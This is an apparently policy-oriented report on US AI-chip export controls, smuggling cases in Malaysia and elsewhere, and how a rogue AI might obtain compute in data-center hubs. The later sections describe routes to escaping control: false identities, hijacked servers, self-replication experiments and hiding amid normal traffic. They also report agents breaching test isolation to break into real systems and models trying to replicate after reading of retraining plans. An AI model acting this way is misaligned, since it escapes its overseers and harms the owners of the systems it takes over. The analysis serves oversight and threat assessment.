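American operators have no exemption from the data-center control. For example, if Oracle serves ByteDance from Johor above the threshold, it needs a license to continue past February unless the machines only run recommender systems. Choosing which videos to show TikTok users might qualify for this exception, but running a chatbot would not. The exception is uncertain for existing services. Katten points out that BIS's introduction to the rule requires operators that serve recommender systems to get a license after 90 days, while the regulation itself exempts them.

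Since October 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips in a third country if such a company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

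This older control has no minimum size. A data center with 100 H100s would be far below 12 million TPP, but on BIS's reading its supplier would have needed a license if a Chinese company was going to use 60 of them.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the agency for discovering a prohibition that the agency says has existed since 2023. The criticism seems fair. BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but the agency didn't state it in the 2023 rule, and its published advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite. A company that relied on that advice now has to decide whether to report conduct it had reason to think was legal.

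### Malaysia and its neighbors

The second part of the rule adds Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips already needed a license. BIS says these five present an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The requirement applies whatever the recipient plans to do with the chips. The commerce secretary can add more countries, in consultation with the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

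A supplier needs no license if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Microsoft can therefore keep importing chips for its own data centers in Johor, while DayOne of Singapore and Telekom Malaysia need BIS's approval. American operators are still subject to the data-center control, so Oracle could bring chips into Johor under the exemption and still need a license because of ByteDance.

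In return for the exemption, the supplier has to report its shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. It also gives the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will learn how many chips American companies receive in Malaysia and where the chips go. The reports probably won't identify customers who rent those chips, unless BIS decides that renting makes someone an end user. An investigator looking for a rogue AI could use the reports to find sites with suitable hardware, but would have to ask the operators who was using it.

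For everyone else in the five countries, BIS reviews applications case by case. That is a less favorable policy than the one for the Gulf:

| Advanced chips going to | License needed? | BIS's review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, US-headquartered recipient | No, if the supplier reports monthly | None |
| Malaysia, any other recipient | Yes | Case by case |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
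| UAE, buyer not on BIS's list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A data center in any of these countries that serves restricted companies above the threshold | Yes | Case by case |
| China, Iran or North Korea | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips going to China |

Malaysia used to face fewer restrictions than Saudi Arabia but now faces a stricter review policy, at least on paper. The effect will depend on how quickly BIS decides. The 2.0 GW of data centers under construction in Malaysia could hold 600,000 to 860,000 current AI chips if developers built all of it for AI. The real number will be smaller because many of the buildings are for ordinary computing and some belong to American companies. Even so, BIS may have to decide on hundreds of thousands of chips for Malaysia alone.

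When reviewing an application, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what its government does. BIS also says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license for some or all American goods.

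These threats concern evasion by restricted companies. If Malaysia ignored an American request to stop a rogue AI, that alone wouldn't count as evasion. But a government that wants licenses for its data-center industry has good reason to stay on friendly terms with BIS, which would probably make it more willing to help.

### The remaining license requirement in the UAE

The diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement is gone, and the basic requirement covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those also in A:5, where the UAE has been since July. BIS therefore had to mention the UAE by name. Otherwise, any buyer there could apparently have imported advanced chips without a license, unless another control applied.

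BIS kept the July arrangement, so an Abu Dhabi cloud company that isn't on the list of approved entities still has to wait for a license but can expect to get one.

Approved entities are still subject to the new data-center control, according to The Legal 500. Core42 and Microsoft can bring chips into the UAE without a license only as long as they don't rent more than the threshold amount to restricted companies. That closes a potentially large gap in the July rule, which did not address rentals.

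### Objections and the comment period

The most serious legal objection is that BIS may lack the authority to make the rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that this clearly covers a foreign company renting out computing power. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law.

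BIS can answer that its rule still controls goods, since a license is needed only when someone exports or transfers a chip. This argument is convincing for new shipments but weaker for a data center whose chips arrived years ago, because BIS then has to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. If a court rejected that description, BIS could still control new chips but would lose much of its control over installed ones.

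Companies are also likely to complain about the cost of compliance. Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" for everyone from chip factories to cloud providers, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. These firms advise the companies that have to comply, so they probably stress the difficulties. Katten is more relaxed about allied countries and tells data centers in Europe that they can keep buying American hardware for ordinary customers, as long as they know who those customers are.

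It is not yet clear how the five countries' governments will respond. They have reason to object to being singled out, especially Singapore and Malaysia, where data centers are a major industry. Their companies also have to compete with American operators that can import the same chips without waiting for a license. But BIS can add countries to the list or tighten its review of their applications, so a government may prefer to negotiate quietly for better treatment, as the UAE did before July. The comment period closes on January 19, less than a month before the February deadline, so any changes BIS makes after that would come too late for some existing services.

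## How well the controls are enforced: diverted chips and hidden customers

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and Chinese AI companies have looked for ways around the controls ever since. What happened to the chips they obtained is the best available evidence on whether people in the hubs know where their hardware is and who uses it.

Smugglers took some of the chips to China. Others stayed in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rented them over a network, which was usually legal before November 2026. The smuggling cases are therefore evidence of how well anyone tracks hardware, and the rentals of how much anyone knew about customers when no rule required them to ask.

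### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centers across Southeast Asia and rents them out. According to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, the company started in 2015 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Alice Huang, a Chinese executive, was a director that year and played an important part in setting it up.

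Megaspeed grew very quickly. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts its imports from 2023 through November 2025 at no fewer than 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, which reportedly also lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

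No one has proved that Megaspeed also smuggled chips. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the company's chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

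The 50,000 are therefore the chips Nvidia could not find at the time, and some or all may never have left Southeast Asia. Even so, Nvidia had lost track of more than a third of a major customer's chips. The warehouses are also odd, because a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from servers in storage, though this one may have been waiting for a building or a power connection.

Two anonymous sources who know Alice Huang made a larger claim, telling The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. As Grunewald notes, nobody knows how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

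The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records, interviewed people and carried out a site check, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the department did not put the company on the Entity List until 17 months later, on November 23, 2026.

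A lack of inspectors doesn't fully explain this delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen". Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also resisted limits on remote access because he feared more trade tension with China. Bessent was in a public dispute with Lutnick's department, so his account is not neutral, but the dates support it.

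### The chief executive's resignation and testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American intelligence agencies believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies it, and nobody has proved it publicly. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump joined its meeting by phone, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

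On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, after years of saying there was no evidence of this. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but had stopped selling to the company after it blocked some inspections.

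Huang was more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which said he did not think Nvidia had ever supplied a buyer with restricted chips while expecting them to end up in China. That could be true even if Nvidia didn't look hard at where its chips went, and members of two House committees thought it hadn't. They had questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors earlier that week, and told reporters that Teter had contradicted Huang. Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the lawmakers' account of a closed session, but Huang's own concession shows that Nvidia loses track of some chips after a few resales.

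### Prosecutions

Only one of the main cases has ended in an admission of guilt. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The other cases are accusations. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* describes two in the United States, and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes one in Taiwan.

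| Case | Admission or accusation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, United States | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas |
| A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others, United States | Sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company; at least $510 million of servers went on to China in spring 2025 | Charged in March 2026 |
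| Earthmade Computer, United States | Sent over $300 million of servers to China in 2023–24, partly through Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers about the end users | Owner arrested; announced in October 2026 |
| Nine people, Taiwan | Illegally exported 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China, after declaring Japan as the destination | Indicted in August 2026 |
| Chief executive of Aperia, Singapore | Ran a smuggling operation | Pleaded not guilty |
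| Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | May have channeled chips to Chinese users | Police investigation |

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors put the purchases at $2.5 billion, a figure often misquoted as the amount smuggled. The diverted amount they specify is about a fifth of that and covers only a few weeks. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok company. Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed more than 100 MW, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centers. Comparing the order with OBON's power supply should have raised questions.

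Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. On November 12 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company bought chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). His answer was legally reasonable, since he could name no law against renting chips to foreigners. By November 24 he was referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

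### How many chips reached China

Estimates differ widely because each method detects a different part of the trade. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives their central figure as 140,000.

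CNAS (2025) fed press reports and other public evidence into a probabilistic model. As one check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers may well exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the total computing power of chips smuggled through the end of 2025. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The rest depends on an assumption about how much smuggling went undetected, so the evidence is much stronger for the low end of the range than for the central estimate. The estimate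 excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be enough to buy around 95,000 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 each. But the difference could have innocent causes, because customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by next destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

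SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. It hasn't disclosed the number of chips or the mix of models. Tom's Hardware converts the estimate to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, counting only the chips' rated power. If the 1.5 GW also covers the rest of the servers and the cooling, it would power about 650,000 B300s at the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's plans.

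C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found much less in trade records. It identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. This total is a minimum because it leaves out any shipment whose customs form omits the chip model.

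An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent" and called it a drop in the bucket. That figure probably understates total diversion, because court cases include only what prosecutors have found and charged. A correction note by Epoch AI implies that the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s in April 2026. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is about 3 percent of that, and its documented cases alone are about 1.5 percent.

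Epoch estimates that three percent of world supply is roughly a third of China's computing power. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Washington allowed those sales in December 2025. Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to an Epoch figure that Fernholz cites in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. If the customs gap does consist of smuggled chips, the number smuggled equals about a third of those imports.

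### What inspectors and sellers can see

BIS staff, such as its export control officer in the UAE, can visit a buyer to check that the goods are where the license or export papers say. But they need permission to enter, and a visit shows only what is there that day. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers of eight chips each, spread over many sites. Reading every serial number would take weeks, so an inspector will normally check a sample. Washington asked Nvidia to do the Megaspeed count, which suggests that BIS did not have the staff to do it.

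A dishonest owner can also prepare for an inspection. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants set up replica servers for auditors to see and moved identification labels onto them. To detect this, an inspector would have had to switch the machines on and read the chips' electronic identities, because a simple count would not have exposed the replicas.

Sales records cover far more chips than visits do, and BIS can demand them from an American company. They reliably show the first buyer but become less useful with each resale, and the seller has a financial reason not to question buyers closely. Approval by the industry has also been a poor guide to a buyer's honesty. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official "Cloud Partner" soon after its purchases began, and Aperia was one of the first companies in Southeast Asia to get that status. The Taiwanese case involved a server trader on a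 list of approved buyers.

Nvidia also tried to limit Chinese rentals by telling its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That is just under the threshold at which BIS believes the older license requirement applies, which is half of a data center's computing power. The cap depends on partners knowing which customers are Chinese and reporting it honestly.

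### Malaysia's permits and planned disclosures

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits to export, transit or transship powerful American AI chips, in addition to its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Under these controls, officials learn about a chip if someone declares it when it leaves or passes through the country, but they learn nothing about chips that stay in Malaysia or the people who rent them. The customs gap can't show whether the permits work, because most of the period it covers was before they were introduced.

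On November 12, 2026, Johari announced a new law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site. He said some tenants of Malaysian data centers had imported chips and then exported them again. If the government knew how many chips a tenant had imported, it could at least ask where they were now.

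The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill for the plan to Parliament in 2027. The disclosures will cover only chips under American export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Chinese-made chips would be exempt even if they could run the same model. It is unclear whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

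Electricity data would reveal a large discrepancy but not a small one. If 50,000 imported chips never ran, the missing demand would be about 70 to 115 MW, which a power company would notice. But the data would not show whether the chips were sitting in a Malaysian warehouse or had gone to China, so somebody would still have to go and look. A thousand missing B300s would lower the demand of a 64 MW site by less than 4 percent, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that.

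Malaysia's government knows even less about customers. In late November its trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators, which rent space and power to tenants with their own servers, may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. The ministry expects to collect customer information under the new requirements. It has also asked Nvidia to be open about who buys its chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

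### Chips that report their location

The main technical proposal is to check roughly where each chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a coded message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a reply reaches a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look closer without copying the key.

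Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. In his statement, he did not explain how it works or how many chips use it. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not yet released a location tool it had been working on. If that tool is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can't have had much experience with it. The Chip Security Act, a bill first proposed in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips and has support in both parties. Hancock reports that lawmakers want to attach it to the annual defense bill.

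Smugglers could keep a chip offline or block its reports. Missing reports would then be a reason to investigate, though chips in storage don't send reports either. Careless owners sometimes expose their chips even without a reporting system. Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 banned B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because Nvidia's monitoring software was visible from outside the network. Lava could identify the chip model but not the building where the chips were kept.

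Location checks would be of little use against a rogue AI that rents chips, because the chips would be where their owner says they are, in Johor or Abu Dhabi, and would pass the check. To find the AI, somebody would have to look at the account or the workload. The customer checks that BIS introduced in November 2026 do concern accounts, but they are mainly about who owns the customer.

### From smugglers to a rogue AI

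Smugglers had advantages that a rogue AI would mostly lack. People founded companies, forged papers, rented warehouses and moved labels from one server to another. Profits paid for this work, and Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within months. The buyers were in China, where the authorities often ignored the trade. American investigators could do very little once a server was running there, whereas Malaysian police and the data center's staff could still reach a program in Johor.

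A rogue AI would also have an easier task in some ways. It would not need to move tons of equipment across a border, and a few servers would be enough to run one copy of itself. Nvidia needed repeated visits to account for tens of thousands of chips that belonged to a customer already under investigation. A small tenant that nobody suspected would attract much less attention.

The evidence shows that hardware in Southeast Asia can go unaccounted for for many months, and that tenants can serve customers whom the government doesn't know about. It does not show that an AI could arrange this without human help, or that a government would be as slow to act against a dangerous program as Washington was against a profitable Nvidia customer.

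It is also weak evidence about the Gulf. None of the cases in the table runs through the UAE or Saudi Arabia, despite American worries about G42's former Chinese ties. But from October 2023 both countries needed licenses for advanced chips, and they received few of these chips until recently. Most buyers in Malaysia needed no license, so smugglers had more chips to divert there. The Gulf's record will be more informative after its large sites have operated for a few years.

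### Large American operators and small resellers

For hardware, the evidence mostly supports the view that large data centers run by American firms have a better record than the obscure companies in these cases. Grunewald observes that in most cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. No case here includes an accusation that Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle lost chips from its own data centers. These companies use the chips they buy and have little reason to risk their supply for a black-market sale.

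American ownership alone does not protect these sites. Hao Global was an American company, and so is Super Micro, whose co-founder faces charges. A site's size doesn't help much either if the tenants bring their own machines. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL, one of Malaysia's best-known companies. YTL could have had excellent guards and accurate power meters without controlling what ran on Speedmatrix's servers.

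Companies that own and run their servers and deal with customers themselves have the better record. This arrangement should help against a rogue AI, because the same company can see the account and stop the machine. But smuggling cases can't show how often such a company misses a false identity or a stolen password. Judging that would require the cloud companies' own figures on fraudulent accounts and how long each one lasted.

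## How a rogue AI could come to run in a hub, and how much computing it would need

A rogue AI could get onto machines in a hub in three ways. It could rent them under the name of a person or company, use someone else's machines without permission, or run there because an operator or government knowingly agreed to host it. Researchers have tested parts of the first two under controlled conditions. Nobody has reported a case of the third.

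A closed model would first have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems, and nobody has reported one doing that outside a test. The first rogue AI in a hub would therefore more likely be an open-weight model, even though the strongest models are closed.

### Renting under a name

To rent machines, an AI needs an identity that passes sign-up checks, a steady source of money, and enough skill to install itself and keep running. A human helper could supply the identity and the money.

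Current systems can manage parts of this without such help. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent made up online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website, but much worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access.

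Software can also buy servers itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of agents that buy their own servers with Bitcoin and start new agents on them. A person launches the first agent and then leaves the network alone. Its creators tested it on a replica of the server market, so the test did not show whether real companies would refuse to sell to the agents.

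Paying the rent may be harder. Anthropic's researchers suggested that an AI could sell its work through an online freelancing service, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s, enough for a mid-sized open-weight model, at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A capable programmer can earn that much, but an AI using a new account with no work history might not.

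The operator's fraud staff, a payment company or the person whose name is on the account might notice such a tenant. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule are also relevant to this route, but they concern restricted owners and much larger rentals.

### Using someone else's machines

An AI that uses machines without permission needs no money or legal name. But it has to find servers that have suitable chips and a security weakness it can exploit, move a very large file onto them, and avoid notice while it keeps expensive hardware busy. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, because few machines open to the internet have the right chips.

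An AI may sometimes already be running in a hub because a customer gave it machines there for another job. In December 2025, researchers linked with Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The case shows an agent using computing power for an unapproved purpose, though mining is not replication.

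The customer who pays for the machines might notice slower work or a higher bill, and the operator might notice odd network traffic. But a rogue AI could hide well in a hub, because large file transfers and busy chips are normal in a data center that runs AI. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up.

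Export controls are barely relevant to this route, because the chips stay with their lawful owner and the customer on record is real. Ordinary computer security matters much more, as does workload tracking like the system G42 is piloting.

### A willing host

A data-center operator might agree to host an AI that earned it money, and a government might want one for research or cyberattacks. The host would have to obtain the AI's weights and keep its staff and foreign partners quiet. It would also have to believe that the benefits outweighed the risk of losing access to American chips.

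An AI that follows its host's orders is a stolen or misused model with a new owner, not a rogue AI. A host that agrees to run an AI is therefore sheltering a rogue one only if it lets the AI run freely or wrongly believes that it controls the AI.

A rogue AI would not need to hide from an operator that had agreed to host it, but employees who knew about it could talk. Foreign intelligence services might also find out, as might the American companies that administer many of the machines in the Gulf. Washington could then refuse further licenses, or let G42's license-free status lapse if G42 were the host.

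### Chips, copies and rent

GLM-5.2, for example, is a large open-weight model with 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes (GB). An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone require 19 chips. The model also needs memory for the tasks in progress, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so running it would realistically take 24 chips, or three servers.

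Operators often compress models to save memory. At 8 bits per parameter, one copy of GLM-5.2 fits on two servers, usually with little loss of quality. At 4 bits it fits on one, with somewhat more loss. The B300s now going to the Gulf have about 288 GB of memory each, so one server with eight of them can hold even the uncompressed model.

The table assumes 16 H100s for each copy of GLM-5.2 and two for each copy of Qwen3.5-122B, the mid-sized model in Air and colleagues' tests. At May 2026 prices, each H100 works out to $2.50 to $4 per hour, though large customers usually pay less.

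| H100s | Copies of GLM-5.2 | Copies of Qwen3.5-122B | Rent per day | Share of the computing power approved for G42 in 2025 | Share of Malaysia's Nvidia AI chip imports, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 50 | $6,000–9,600 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 750 | 46 | 375 | $45,000–72,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 625 | 5,000 | $600,000–960,000 | 8% | 4% |

The table's fifth column also applies to Saudi Arabia, because Humain received the same approval as G42. The Malaysian column counts every imported chip as one H100, which is only an approximation. Even 10,000 H100s are a fifth of the chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed.

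The chips could do more work than the number of copies suggests, because one copy can handle many tasks at once. Estimates from an Anthropic study described below imply that an H100 produces about 1,300 tokens per second with Gemma4-26B, a small model. GLM-5.2 probably needs around ten times as much computation per token, so each chip would produce about 130 tokens per second. At that rate, 750 H100s would produce nearly 100,000 tokens per second, enough for about 2,000 agents that each write 50 tokens per second. 100 H100s could run about 260 such agents, and 10,000 could run about 26,000. A well-tuned cluster would probably produce more tokens per chip.

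Thickstun's doubt that enough suitable hardware exists therefore doesn't apply to a single copy of GLM-5.2. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, says it is very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. That seems right for a single copy, at least if closed models aren't many times larger than GLM-5.2.

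### Replication experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told an agent to break into a server with a known type of weakness and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

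| Model doing the work | Released | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Qwen3.5-122B broke in and gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs where it didn't refuse, but it usually failed afterwards, while handing over to a second agent or moving the files. An earlier experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the model direct access to the target, so it didn't have to break in. Air and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B, an older and smaller model, copied itself in 70 percent of those trials. The Fudan setup is closer to the situation of an AI that rents its machines, since a paying customer already has access.

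A copy can make further copies, but less reliably. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If the steps are independent, an attempt at three copies in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain, from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single prompt and did not intervene. Copying itself across a border was no harder for the agent than copying itself between machines in the same building, but investigators would have needed help in four countries.

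The targets were very easy to break into because each had one simple weakness, lacked the usual defenses, and stored login details where few real websites would. The prompt also named the server to attack, so the agents never had to find a machine with suitable chips.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) built around an open-weight model that runs on one chip. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent. That is lower than the share of machines the worm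 took over, probably because it is the rate for a single attempt and the worm had a week to try again.

Only some of the infected machines needed an AI chip. When the worm reached a machine with one, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model. A rogue AI could use a hub in the same way, running the model on a few powerful servers there while most of its activity took place elsewhere. Cutting off those servers would then disable much of that activity too, unless the AI had other servers that could run the model.

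The Toronto team planted the flaws and wrote elaborate software to guide the model, so the experiment is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could build than of what an AI would do by itself. The team also left out any means of hiding, so a data center's security staff would probably have noticed this version quickly.

In all these experiments the agents copied themselves because people told them to. Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but that AISI saw no model try to replicate unprompted. In other researchers' tests, some models have tried to do so unprompted, usually after reading that someone planned to retrain or replace them.

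### The Hugging Face incident

The nearest real case is OpenAI's accident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on difficult hacking exercises and had meant to isolate many of them from each other and from the internet. The agents found they could leave messages for one another in a system that stores software packages, and found a way to reach the internet through other systems with limited outside connections.

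On July 10 and 11, the agents used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. According to Sharma, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message channel and about 700 had taken part in activity involving Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that most of the activity came from an internal research prototype called IM1, and that OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, more than a week after the break-in.

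The incident included several steps of the unauthorized route. The agents found a weakness, broke into another company's machines and ran programs there without permission. But their own models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. As far as anyone has reported, no copy of IM1 or of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, ever ended up on a machine outside the company. OpenAI could therefore still stop the agents by shutting down its own servers, which would not stop an AI running in a refuge. The agents were also trying to get better results in an exercise and had no evident reason to keep a copy of themselves anywhere.

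Skeptics blame the break-in on the people who ran the test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, supports Misra's criticism of OpenAI's lax security. He told Gulf News that the break-in was an example of negligence, not of an extremely capable AI going rogue.

The skeptics' explanation fits Anthropic's similar incidents very well. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. It also said the models had not tried to escape or copy themselves.

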